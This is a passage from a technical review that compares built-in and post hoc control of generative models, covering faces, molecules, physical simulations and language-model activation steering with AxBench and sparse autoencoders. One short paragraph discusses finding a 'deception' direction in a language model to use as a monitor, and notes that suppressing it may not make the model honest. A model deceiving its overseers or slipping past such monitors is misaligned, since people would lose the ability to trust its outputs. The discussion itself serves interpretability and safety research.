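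A score of 8.7% is strangely low for a model trained to match its condition. Ismail and colleagues also tested InfoGAN, which learns its codes without labels. Across the five face concepts they scored separately, InfoGAN averaged 7.2% and the conditional GAN 7.0%. Even an arbitrary change to a code will push some borderline images across the classifier's threshold, and the conditional GAN seems to have achieved little more than that, which makes it a very weak baseline.

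Other conditional models have done much better on similar tests. The plain conditional VAE that Klys and colleagues trained produced the requested expression in 63% of edited faces, whereas the one in Ismail and colleagues' comparison produced a smile in 8.9%. The datasets and classifiers differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. The older conditional GAN with an encoder that Lample and colleagues tested is a closer match, since it largely ignored the smile attribute. Ismail and colleagues used an encoder to train their concept-layer GAN. If their conditional GANs also had one, the codes could have carried the smile in the same way.

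The test may also include unusual combinations. Smiling, high cheekbones and an open mouth tend to go together, so switching on "smiling" alone should produce a smile with a closed mouth and without high cheekbones. A conditional model trained on few such faces may follow the majority of its inputs and leave the face unsmiling.

Ismail and colleagues' test with several concepts at once gives this explanation some support. ACGAN's score rose from 7.5% with one requested concept to 55.0% with five, overtaking the built-in layer, which rose from 29.3% to 36.0%. But InfoGAN, which is trained without labels, also rose, from 6.8% to 32.6%. So much of the increase must come from the way the test works, perhaps because some of the five concepts were already present. ACGAN's lead over InfoGAN is probably real, but the ordinary conditional GAN, at 35.7%, again did little better than InfoGAN.

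Balaji and colleagues provide a cleaner check of whether unrealistic requests are part of the problem. They compared changing a single concept with requesting the nearest combination in the training data that contained it. With 35 balanced concepts, requesting the nearest combination raised the conditional model's success at adding a substructure from 15.4% to 24.7%. With 10, it raised success only from 16.1% to 18.5%. Unrealistic requests would help explain this difference, because changing one concept in a list of 35 is more likely to create a combination that never occurs than changing one in a list of 10.

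Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, studied how flaws in the training data weaken conditioning. They trained text-to-image models on synthetic pictures of one coloured shape partly covering another. The original dataset had 1,000 images of each of 54 shape and colour combinations. They then damaged it by making a concept scarce, leaving concepts out of the captions, or always showing two concepts together. Even minor damage made prompts much less effective.

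They compared prompting with a post hoc control on the same models. With the model's weights frozen, they fitted a steering vector to images of the wanted combination and added it either to the prompt's embedding or to the activations in the middle of the U-Net. An output counted as a success only if the colours and shapes of both objects were right, so any side effect on these counted as a failure. Steering often produced combinations that prompts could not. It needed only a small number of training images containing the concept, but failed with fewer. It also did poorly when the captions had omitted the concept, because the model had not learned to separate it from other concepts. They also examined the same three problems in real images, using CelebA and Stable Diffusion.

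This is good evidence that a finished model can contain a concept its trained-in control doesn't reach. It is weaker evidence for the post hoc route in general, because the steering vector had extra supervision from example images of the exact combination the user wanted. A developer with such images could also fine-tune the conditional model on them.

### All three methods on one generator

A matched comparison is missing for faces, but Balaji and colleagues ran one on small molecules. They trained a conditional VAE, a VAE with a built-in concept layer, and a post hoc controller, all on the same basic design. Each cell in the table below gives the success rate for adding a substructure, followed in brackets by the share of the other concepts that stayed unchanged.

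| Concepts | Conditional VAE | Built-in layer | Post hoc controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, balanced | 16% (78%) | 32% (55%) | 19% (67%) |
| 10, balanced and uncorrelated | 25% (75%) | 32% (63%) | 20% (68%) |
| 35, balanced | 15% (79%) | 18% (71%) | 19% (68%) |
| 35, balanced and uncorrelated | 15% (79%) | 14% (73%) | 13% (71%) |

The ranking from faces does not hold here. The built-in layer clearly beats the post hoc controller on the short lists, and all three methods have similar success rates on the long lists. The conditional model disturbs the other concepts least, partly because its control is weaker on the short lists. On the longest uncorrelated list, though, it succeeds slightly more often than the others and still has fewer side effects.

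The built-in layer also brought the generated molecules closer to the reference set. The Fréchet ChemNet Distance, a chemical counterpart of FID, fell from 6.60 to between 4.49 and 6.14, depending on the concepts.

These results do not overturn the ones on faces, because the generator was weak and the built-in layer was simpler than that of Ismail and colleagues, without a pair of embeddings for each concept. Balaji and colleagues suspect that information leaked around the named concepts, and plan to try the paired design. Still, the experiment suggests that the ranking of methods on CelebA may not hold in general.

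### Newer concept layers

Later image work has revised both kinds of layer. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) object to the unknown channel in the post hoc autoencoder because users cannot read it and it may interfere with edits. Their own post hoc method, *CoCo-Bot*, removes this channel. The method denoises a random vector into a latent code for StyleGAN2, guided by a sum of energy functions, one per concept. Users request a concept by giving its energy a weight of 1 and exclude it by giving its energy a small negative weight.

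Kim and colleagues report a concept accuracy of 75.70% and an FID of 9.74, compared with 74.38% and 9.77 for their own run of the post hoc autoencoder. They give no error bars or steerability scores, and differences this small could easily be noise. Their claim that all information passes through the concepts seems too strong. Eight yes-or-no properties allow only 256 combinations, so most of what distinguishes one face from another must come from the random starting vector, which is no easier to interpret than an unknown channel.

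Kim and colleagues' rerun of the autoencoder is more informative. Its concept accuracy was nearly twelve points lower than the 86.04% Kulkarni and colleagues had reported with supervised labels. The two teams may have measured accuracy somewhat differently, and Kim and colleagues used only 5,000 images, but the post hoc figures seem to depend on the implementation too.

*Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* argues that a concept layer inside the network is better suited to a GAN, which generates an image in one step, than to a diffusion model, which runs its network many times. This fits the built-in layer's lower score in diffusion models (13.8%) than in GANs (25.6%). The paper instead proposes CBDiffuse, a built-in method that assigns concepts to channels of the latent space where denoising takes place, and reports better steerability than prior work on CelebA-HQ and CUB.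 Some of the post hoc route's lead on diffusion models may therefore be due to poor placement of the older built-in layer.

### The quality tax in face generation

A 3D morphable model (3DMM) describes a face with separate sets of numbers for identity, expression, lighting and pose. *Removing the Quality Tax in Controllable Face Generation* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two routes for using these numbers to control a GAN. Rigging fits them to the latent space of a trained generator, which preserves image quality but limits control to what the latent space allows. Conditioning uses them during training, which gives better control but has usually made the images worse.

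Earlier conditioned models lost much more image quality. DiscoFaceGAN and 3D-FM GAN had FIDs of 12.9 and 12.2, while an unconditional StyleGAN2 scored 3.78. DiscoFaceGAN was built on the older StyleGAN, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Its developers called the loss an unavoidable result of adding control, but Huang and colleagues attributed it to unnecessary constraints in training.

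One such constraint compares the generated photograph $x$ with a computer rendering $r(p)$ of the requested 3DMM parameters $p$, pixel by pixel:

$$\|x-r(p)\|^2.$$

The rendering lacks features such as glasses, so this loss penalises a realistic photograph for including them. It also pushes all the images generated for the same $p$ towards a single picture, whatever the random code. Huang and colleagues use a face-reconstruction network $F$ to estimate the 3DMM parameters from the generated photograph, and compare only the renderings:

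$$\|R(F(x))-R(p)\|^2.$$

Here $R$ produces a rendered face together with maps of its surface colour and orientation. $F$ ignores anything the 3DMM doesn't describe, such as glasses and hair, so these can vary freely. Early in training, the generated images are too poor for the reconstruction network to give meaningful estimates, so the team starts by feeding it the rendering and gradually blends in the generated photograph.

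The resulting model had an FID of 3.93, almost as good as the unconditional generator's. But precision, which measures how realistic individual images are, fell from 0.692 to 0.549, while recall, which measures how much of the real variety the generator covers, rose from 0.431 to 0.531. Although the FIDs are similar, the new model's faces are more varied but less reliably realistic, so it has not completely removed the loss of quality.

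In tests on smaller images, image quality and the independence of the controls both depended on where the condition was supplied. The full method had an FID of 8.73. Supplying the condition only at the lowest-resolution stage, instead of throughout the generator, worsened FID to 13.3 and made every control less independent of the others. Giving the condition to the discriminator as well made all four controls more independent but worsened FID to 17.5.

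Huang and colleagues suggest that the discriminator had too little data, because each set of 3DMM values came with only one real photograph. The same shortage could have hurt the conditional GAN in the CelebA test. Eight yes-or-no concepts have 256 possible combinations, but 40 have about a trillion, so many photographs would be the only example of their combination of labels.

To measure side effects, the team varied one set of 3DMM numbers, estimated all of them from the generated images, and compared the intended changes with the unintended ones. The new model beat DiscoFaceGAN on all four controls, although only narrowly on lighting. The estimates came from the same reconstruction network that had guided training, which may have inflated the scores. The new model also did better in a check with separate attribute classifiers, with a DCI disentanglement score of 0.83 compared with 0.66.

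Huang and colleagues left rigging methods out of their experiments, arguing that the latent space limits how well such methods can work. That argument doesn't establish how strict the limit is, and a good latent space might allow all the control a user needs. Their results show that conditioning can reduce quality much less than earlier models suggested, but not that it gives better control than rigging.

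## Evidence from physical and scientific data

It is hard to draw firm conclusions from tests on faces, partly because a smile has no unit of measurement, so every score depends on a classifier or a panel of raters. Simulated scientific data avoid this problem because the properties of interest are inputs to the program that generates the images, so their true values are known. For example, if a program draws a galaxy with a half-light radius of 0.5 arcseconds, that value is recorded with the image.

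### Tying latent variables to known quantities

In *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025) used such a simulator to test Aux-VAE, a VAE whose training ties the first $d$ latent variables to $d$ known quantities and leaves the rest free to encode everything else.

The tie comes mainly from the prior, the distribution towards which the KL term pulls the encoder. An ordinary VAE uses the same prior for every image. Aux-VAE uses the image's own known quantities $u_1,\dots,u_d$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

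$$z_j \sim N(u_j, 1/n)\ \text{ for } j \le d, \qquad z_j \sim N(0,1)\ \text{ for } j > d,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation for a tied variable is only 0.01, so an encoder that places $z_1$ far from the true radius incurs a large penalty. Further penalties push the correlation between each quantity and its own variable towards 1, and its correlations with all the other variables towards 0. They include correlations between powers of the variables, which catch some curved relationships. The free variables may correlate with each other in any way.

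The team simulated 16,384 small galaxy images from five independently sampled quantities: brightness, radius, two components of shear (a distortion of the galaxy's shape) and the telescope's blur. They compared Aux-VAE with a β-VAE, which uses no labels, and with IDVAE, an earlier method that does. Their score, the Linear Disentanglement Score (LDS), is the share of a quantity's correlations that belongs to its best-matching latent variable, averaged over the quantities:

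$$\mathrm{LDS} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\max_l |\mathrm{Corr}(u_j,z_l)|}{\sum_l |\mathrm{Corr}(u_j,z_l)|}.$$

| Data | Quantities supplied in training | β-VAE | IDVAE | Aux-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | All five | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Galaxies | Radius and shear | – | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Galaxies | Brightness and blur | – | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Cars3D | Known factors | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
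| dSprites | Known factors | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

An older score gives the same ranking. But Aux-VAE's penalties act directly on the correlations that LDS measures, so part of its lead on LDS comes from what it was trained to do. Like the mutual information gap, LDS does not penalise a latent variable shared by several quantities. If one latent variable equals $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$ and no other variable correlates with either quantity, both quantities get a perfect score of 1.

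The tests on outputs are more reassuring, though less precise. When the team supplied radius and shear, moving each tied variable visibly changed the quantity it was tied to. Brightness, which they had left out, was spread over several free variables, so no single variable controlled it. In another test, they added noise to one part of the latent code and measured the damage to the image. Noise in the free variables did no damage when training had covered all five quantities, but a lot when it had covered only brightness and blur.

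The extra structure seems to have little effect on image quality. Ganguli and colleagues found Aux-VAE's reconstructions about as good as the β-VAE's, while those of IDVAE, which has no free variables, got worse when important quantities were missing. Their search over settings showed no strict trade-off between squared error and LDS. The setting they chose for galaxies had a squared error of 0.000018 and an LDS of 0.88, but another had less than half the error and an LDS of 0.92.

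Leung and colleagues ran a similar sweep on their labelled autoencoder. Starting from one simulated galaxy, they raised the brightness variable and saw no change in shape, then raised the size variable and saw no change in overall brightness. Both teams judged their sweeps by eye, though it would not have been difficult to run a stronger test by measuring the decoded galaxies with standard astronomical software.

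### Physics inside the decoder

Engineers often know part of the process that produced their data. Koune and Cicirello (2025), in *Adversarial Disentanglement by Backpropagation with Physics-Informed Variational Autoencoder*, build the known part into the decoder:

$$\hat x = f(z_x) + g(z_c, z_y).$$

Here $f$ is a physical model whose inputs $z_x$ are quantities such as mass or stiffness, and $g$ is a neural network that corrects for whatever $f$ omits. Labels tie $z_c$ to operating conditions such as temperature, and $z_y$ to the state of the structure, such as damage.

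The variables in $z_x$ should represent the physical quantities in the formula for $f$, but $g$ is flexible enough to model the same effects. In one simulated case, sensors measure how far a beam sags under a load placed somewhere along it. The formula for $f$ includes the load's position, but in a model without further constraints, $g$ accounted for most of the effect of moving the load. The variable named "load position" no longer represented that position, even though the sum $f+g$ fitted the measurements.

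Koune and Cicirello fix this with adversarial training. They reverse the error signal that passes from $g$ back to the encoder and multiply it by a small number $\lambda$. The encoder then learns to remove from $z_c$ and $z_y$ whatever helps $g$ reconstruct the measurements, while two auxiliary predictors preserve the information about conditions and damage. With $\lambda = 1/256$, $g$ no longer responded to the load's position. The value of $\lambda$ has to be chosen carefully, because in a second case, an oscillating weight on a spring, a large $\lambda$ left the encoder unable to capture any of the quantities.

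Keeping the network from overriding the formula doesn't make the formula correct. If it omits something, its variables can shift to compensate. The oscillator shows how. The formula assumes a spring stiffness of 1 N/m, but in the simulated data the stiffness depends on the temperature $T$ in degrees Celsius:

$$k = 1 + 0.01\,(20 - T).$$

At 0 °C the stiffness is 1.2. Ignoring friction, a 1.5 kg weight then oscillates with a squared frequency of $1.2/1.5 = 0.8$. With a stiffness of 1, the formula gives the same frequency only if the mass is $1/0.8 = 1.25$ kg. If the formula alone were fitted to the motion, it would therefore underestimate the mass on a cold day.

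Koune and Cicirello saw this kind of compensation in their third case, a population of simulated bridges. The test vehicle's mass was known, but the load it put on a bridge varied by up to 10% because it did not always drive along the same line. Neither the physical model nor the labels described this variation, and the trained model absorbed part of it into "effective" stiffness values for the bridge's supports. Changing the stiffness variable would still change the output according to the physical model, but an engineer could not treat its value as a measurement of the supports' actual stiffness.

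Letting $g$ explain everything can make uncertainty estimates too narrow. Without adversarial training, the oscillator model also learned random variation in the starting position, which no label described, and its estimates were narrower. The wider estimates from adversarial training better reflected how much the formula leaves out.

*Learning Interpretable PDE Representations for Generative Reconstructions with Structured Sparsity* (Tsao, Chaney and Veveakis, 2026) replaces the neural decoder with a numerical solver for an assumed differential equation, so every output obeys that equation. The latent variables are the equation's coefficients and source terms, which means each has a physical meaning before training starts. A diffusion model refines estimates of these variables from sparse, noisy measurements.

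The data may still fail to determine the variables' values. Tsao and colleagues acknowledge that different sets of coefficients can fit the same measurements about equally well, a problem called equifinality. One of their equations, with the source term left out, is

$$-\kappa\nabla^2 u + k^2 u = u_0.$$

If the input $u_0$ is a single wave with wavenumber $q$, the solver divides its height by $\kappa q^2 + k^2$. For $q=1$, the choices $\kappa=1, k^2=3$ and $\kappa=2, k^2=2$ both give a divisor of 4, so this measurement cannot distinguish them. Adding a wave with $q=2$ would distinguish them, because the divisors for that wave are 7 and 10. Tsao and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, using measurements from several times instead of one.

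### Frequency and amplitude without labels

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Physics to Representation*, examined what a model learns about physical quantities without labels. They trained an audio encoder only on sounds that a synthesiser built from tones, pulses and noise. The task was to reconstruct a spectrogram (a picture of a sound's frequencies over time) with 75% of it hidden. They then froze the encoder and compared its activations with the synthesiser's settings.

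| Quantity | Accuracy of a linear probe ($R^2$) | Mutual information gap | Mutual information with one selected neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.995 | 0.006 | 1.73 |
| Amplitude | 0.992 | 0.127 | 1.47 |
| Timing | 0.955 | 0.128 | 0.49 |

The probe, a linear regression fitted with the true values, recovered all three quantities almost perfectly. But the gap scores were close to 0, the worst possible value, because for each quantity a second neuron was almost as informative as the best one.

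A simple case shows how both can be true. Suppose two neurons each equal the frequency plus a little independent noise. Either one predicts the frequency well and their average predicts it better, but the gap is zero. Raising only one of them would produce a code in which the two differ more than in any training example. To raise the frequency, a user would have to raise both together, along the direction $(1,1)$. The latent space contains the quantities, but its coordinate axes don't isolate them, so with hundreds of neurons, finding the right direction for a quantity requires examples with known values.

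Principal component analysis did not remove the need for labels. Liu and colleagues report that the first component mostly captured amplitude and that information about frequency peaked in the fifth, which they interpret as disentanglement at the level of subspaces. But those components had mutual information of only 1.03 with amplitude and 1.41 with frequency, lower than the values for single neurons in the table. Identifying the fifth component as the one for frequency also required comparing it with the true values.

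"Amplitude" here means how strong a sound is relative to the background noise. The synthesiser rescales every sound to the same peak level, so the property does not control volume.

Liu and colleagues tested the encoder but did not edit any sounds. Their results may not carry over to editing, because the best direction for reading a quantity can be the wrong one for changing it. For example, let $f$ be frequency and $a$ amplitude, and suppose that the activations are $h = (f+a,\ a)$. The probe that reads frequency is $h_1 - h_2$, with weights $(1,-1)$, but moving the activations by $(1,-1)$ raises the frequency by 2 and lowers the amplitude by 1. Moving them along $(1,0)$ changes frequency alone. Finding this direction requires labels for amplitude as well as frequency, or an experiment on outputs.

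### Comparisons on molecules and proteins

Molecules should be a good place to compare the two approaches, because software can compute many of their properties exactly. But few studies of molecules or proteins make a clean comparison, because most change the generator or its training data as well as when the control is applied. The experiment by Balaji and colleagues is unusual in testing three kinds of control on one basic design.

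*Controlled Generation with Equivariant Variational Flow Matching* (2025) reports a result that favours the post hoc route. Its method uses a separately trained property classifier to guide a generator trained without property labels. On QM9, a dataset of small molecules, its outputs missed the requested property value by 2.25 on average, compared with 2.76 for EDM, a diffusion model trained with the property as an input. The two generators have different designs, so some of the improvement may come from a better base model.

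*DriftingMol* (2026) tested control over a frozen VAE that generates molecules in a text notation. All of the VAE's samples were valid molecules, and 98.9% were distinct. Four standard types of conditional generator were trained to produce latent codes for a requested QED, the drug-likeness score. The correlation between requested and delivered values was about 0.014, which is practically no control. A linear method reached 0.046, with a standard deviation of 0.150. The paper presents these as diagnostic baselines that were not tuned exhaustively, but they show that a latent space can work well for generating molecules and still allow little control over their properties, even with labels.

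*Latent Flow Matching for Molecular Graph Generation* (2026) uses a similar arrangement and gets the opposite result. When generation was guided in a latent space learned without property labels, the molecules closely followed the requested logP and molecular weight. The paper compared two such spaces under the same procedure, and a variational autoencoder's space was easier to steer than an ordinary autoencoder's. The choice of property probably matters too. Molecular weight is a sum over atoms, and software commonly estimates logP the same way, whereas QED combines several properties in a nonlinear formula. Even so, DECAFS moved average QED towards its target, though with a wide spread.

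These mixed results support the rule in *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which fits linear probes to a frozen molecular VAE. The rule is that a direction must meaningfully change the decoded molecules, even if it predicts the property well in latent space.

Two other studies illustrate how hard it is to match the conditions:

- *STAR-VAE* (2025) compares four approaches to requesting a given ease of synthesis, with 3,003 attempts each and the same scoring software. One competitor, MolGPT, learned from scratch on 9,990 molecules, while another, REINVENT 4, was a pretrained model adapted to the same molecules. A difference between them could come from pretraining instead of the method of control.
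- *Steering Protein Language Models* (2025) has a closer match. For proteins resembling the enzyme lysozyme, it compares adding a steering vector to a finished model's activations with fine-tuning the model on examples that have the desired property. The steering vector also draws on 100 examples without the property, which fine-tuning does not use. A predictor, not a laboratory, decides which proteins count as heat-stable or soluble, so both methods can inherit its mistakes.

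### Correlated quantities

Some properties are linked by nature, and no training method can separate them completely. Wang and colleagues give the example of alkanes, simple chains of carbon and hydrogen, which generally become less soluble in water as they get larger. If a user asks a model for a large, highly soluble alkane, there may be no such molecule to generate.

More often the quantities can vary separately, but their effects on the data overlap. The simulator behind *pop-cosmos* describes each galaxy with 16 physical parameters. The study's β-VAE, trained without those parameters, used five latent variables to reproduce the spectra to within about 2%. The team matched these variables to stellar mass, recent star formation, dust and two aspects of the gas's ionisation. Neither the stars' age nor their metallicity (their content of elements heavier than helium) had its own variable.

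This is a reasonable summary of the spectra, because dust and metallicity both redden a galaxy's light and their effects are partly interchangeable. But an astronomer who wants to adjust a galaxy's age would have to change several variables together, and would need galaxies of known age to work out how.

Labels do not determine how a model should treat correlated properties. Aux-VAE's galaxies avoided this problem because the simulator sampled every quantity independently. Suppose instead that size and brightness have a correlation of 0.6. A latent variable that equals size exactly then also has a correlation of 0.6 with brightness, which Aux-VAE penalises. A variable uncorrelated with brightness can have a correlation of at most $\sqrt{1-0.6^2} = 0.8$ with size. If we count only simple correlations and weight them equally, the penalty is 0.6 for the exact variable and as low as $1-0.8 =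 0.2$ for the uncorrelated one.

The correlation penalties would therefore favour a variable that measures a galaxy's size relative to others of the same brightness, which is not how astronomers usually measure size. The prior would still pull the variable towards size itself, so the outcome would depend on the weights. LDS would also be misleading, because a model whose two variables equalled size and brightness exactly would score only $1/(1+0.6) = 0.63$.

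### Requests outside the training range

Chemists often want a molecule that is better than any in the training data. An older comparison by Wang and colleagues tested how high several generators could score on penalised logP, which combines logP with ease of synthesis and ring size. The best molecule in the ZINC dataset scored 4.52. MoFlow, a normalizing flow, reached 4.96, and JT-VAE, a VAE for molecules, reached 5.30. Three models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring outputs, reached 7.98, 12.23 and 13.70.

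Further training can push a generator beyond the range of its data. The results may not be useful, because a formula that favours oily molecules can reward long carbon chains that chemists don't want. On QED, none of the five models generated a molecule that scored above the dataset's best, 0.948.

Koune and Cicirello tested extrapolation more systematically on their simulated bridges, although their models predicted damage from measurements rather than generating anything. They divided the possible support stiffnesses into four regions. In the easier test, the models trained on three regions and were tested on the fourth. In the harder one, they trained on one region and were tested on the other three.

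| Model | Trained on three regions ($R^2$) | Trained on one region ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed VAE, adversarial | 0.943 | 0.809 |
| Physics-informed VAE, not adversarial | 0.905 | 0.676 |
| Gaussian process regression | 0.957 | 0.820 |
| Linear regression | 0.863 | 0.617 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.839 | 0.365 |

Every model predicted less accurately for unfamiliar bridges, and the ordinary neural network almost failed. The adversarial physics-informed model performed better than the other physics-informed one, though the two also had different encoders. Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method with no physical model, did slightly better than both. Koune and Cicirello call this a negative result. Built-in physics made the latent variables easier to interpret but did not improve predictions for these bridges.

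A developer can at least keep users from extrapolating without noticing. Tsao and colleagues restrict each coefficient of their equation to a fixed interval, so a user cannot request a value outside it. A neural network that takes a number as input usually has no such limit, and may turn an impossible request into a plausible-looking output. *Latent Flow Matching for Molecular Graph Generation* takes the milder precaution of plotting delivered values against requested ones and shading the range of the training data, so a chemist can see which requests fall outside it.

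## Steering a language model after training

A text property such as "about baseball" has no unit of measurement, so researchers usually test control over a language model by using another language model to judge its output.

People usually control a language model by describing the property they want in the prompt. Activation steering, the post hoc alternative, changes the model's activations while it generates text and leaves its weights unchanged.

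### Two ways to change the activations

The simplest steering vector comes from labelled examples. A developer runs the model on texts that have the property and on texts that lack it, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h\in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h\in H^-} h, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

$H^+$ and $H^-$ are the two sets of activations, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This method, called difference of means, picks up everything that differs between the two sets. Suppose one entry of the activations represents baseball and another represents informality, and the averages are $(4,3)$ for the baseball texts and $(1,1)$ for the others. Their difference is $v = (3,2)$, so adding it makes the writing more informal as well as more about baseball.

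A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies directions without labelled examples, one for each of its features. Let $z_i$ be the current value of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. Setting the feature to a chosen value $c$ gives

$$h' = h + (c - z_i)\,d_i.$$

If the feature is at 2 and the developer wants it at 10, the developer moves the activations 8 units along $d_i$. If the feature is at 12, the developer moves them back 2 units. Many researchers instead add the same multiple of $d_i$ every time, whatever the feature's current value.

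### AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with prompting and fine-tuning. They steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, open models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. For each of the four layers, they drew 500 concepts from automatically written descriptions of SAE features, so in principle the SAE had a feature for every concept tested.

The methods that learn from labels received 144 examples per concept, half of which were responses that included the concept. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept, and the team placed it before the user's instruction. The steering test used ten ordinary instructions per concept. The team tried 14 steering strengths, used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept, and scored it on the other five.

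A judge model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read as fluent English ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{f}},$$

or 0 if any of the three is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, print some scored examples. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered with an "alcohol" feature answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was $3/(0.5+0.5+1) = 1.5$. Asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered with a "China" feature described Beijing. That response got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, and so 0 overall.

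The table shows average results from Wu and colleagues. Detection is a separate test of whether the method can identify texts that contain the concept. Its measure, AUROC, is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher detection score than a text without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
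| LoReFT, a trained edit to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA, a low-rank adapter | – | 0.615 |
| Rank-1 representation finetuning | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature matched by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The SAE scores come from adding the feature's direction. Setting the feature to a fixed value did worse still, at 0.088.

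Every method in the table except prompting attaches a control to a finished model, and the scores for these controls range from 0.098 to 0.741. Since all of them are added after training, timing can't explain the range. Labels explain part of it, since LoReFT and LoRA learn from labelled examples and the SAE does not. What a method learns from the labels also matters. Difference of means and rank-1 representation finetuning used the same 144 examples, and both add a single direction to the activations, but rank-1 representation finetuning scored more than twice as high. It trains its direction jointly to detect the concept and to make the example responses more probable when the direction is added. Wu and colleagues put the cost at less than one cent per concept.

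Strength always came at a price. For every steering method, a larger $\alpha$ made the model follow the user's instruction less well.

### Reading a property and setting it

The two SAE rows matter most for AI safety. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The linear probe is a more extreme case, with nearly the best detection and nearly the worst steering. In real language models, as in the audio example with frequency and amplitude, a good direction for reading a property can be a poor one for setting it.

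Safety researchers hope to find directions for properties such as deception. A direction that reliably detects deception could be used as a monitor, but weakening it might not make the model honest. AxBench doesn't directly test whether it would, because its concepts are mostly topics and kinds of wording, and it adds them rather than removing them.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, found the same gap on ten much simpler topics, including coffee, chess and yoga. Their probes classified every test sentence correctly, yet steering with them required large changes to the activations and often produced repetitive text. They blame this on accidental correlations in the training sentences. For SAEs, they blame the labels. A feature described as "references to coffee" sometimes encoded beans, and raising it only sometimes produced the word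 "coffee". Prompting beat all the interpretability methods at bringing in the topic while keeping the text coherent.

Poor labels can only partly explain why SAEs steer poorly in AxBench, because choosing features by how well they detected a concept in labelled examples should have corrected many of those labels. Another cause is that this selection tested only the encoder, which determines when a feature is active, while steering uses the feature's decoder direction.

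*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes two roles that a feature can play. An input feature responds to certain words in the text so far, while an output feature makes certain words more likely to come next. One input feature is active on the word "primary". Raising it moderately had no visible effect on the topic, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Few features play both roles. In the Gemma-2 models, input features dominated the early layers and output features the late ones.

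Output features can be found by raising each feature once on a neutral prompt and measuring how probable its associated words become. This output score requires one pass through the model and no labelled data. On AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 gave steering scores of 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at the other, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported.

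The filter accounts for only part of this apparent threefold improvement. When Arad and colleagues reran the test without it, they already got 0.293 and 0.387, so most of the gain at the second layer came before any filtering. They suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge may explain the difference. The filter also drops concepts from the average, so 0.546 covers only concepts whose features passed, while LoRA's 0.602 at the same layer covers all 500. In a random sample of features from all layers, even a threshold ten times looser removed about 60% of them.

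### The 2026 reply for sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen made a fuller case for SAEs in May 2026. They replaced the automatic descriptions with human-written tags from posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as cooking, law and physics. For every feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a low output score, then kept the 50 best-matching pairs. For each pair, they tried 20 steering strengths on 20 instructions and used cross-validation to choose the strength and score it.

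On several forums, SAE steering of Gemma-2-9B came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but stayed below prompting. The gap with prompting mostly disappeared on the concept rating alone, so much of it must have come from fluency and instruction-following. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and recommend it more for research than for products.

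This is evidence that some SAE features control what their labels describe, but it is weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, and nobody retrained LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. The tags seem to be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on AxBench's descriptions, so LoRA might well have scored higher on them too.

Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that AxBench held SAEs back by using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for every concept, so this can't explain the difference. The new study did, however, use more instructions to choose the strength. The output score doesn't explain much either, because leaving it out lowered performance only modestly. The method may not transfer easily, since Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a public set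 of SAEs.

A bigger concern is that keeping the 50 best pairs means starting from the features and finding tags that fit them, whereas a user starts with a concept and needs a feature for it. Suppose a user has 200 concepts, the SAE has good features for 50 of them, and steering scores 0.6 on those and 0.1 on the rest. A study of the best 50 would report 0.6, but the user would get an average of $(50\times0.6 + 150\times0.1)/200 = 0.225$.

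When Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features their procedure had picked but went back to the old automatic descriptions, steering still worked better than with randomly chosen features. The procedure evidently finds features that are easier to steer with, as well as better labels for them.

AxBench also favours SAEs, since it took its concepts from descriptions of their features. Neither study shows what happens with an arbitrary concept, and as Bhalla and colleagues point out, an SAE is not guaranteed to contain a given feature. Paulo and Belrose add to this problem by showing that retraining an SAE with a new random seed changes many of its features. A fairer test would fix the list of concepts first, give each method the same labelled examples, and count a missing feature as a failure.

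### Predicting side effects

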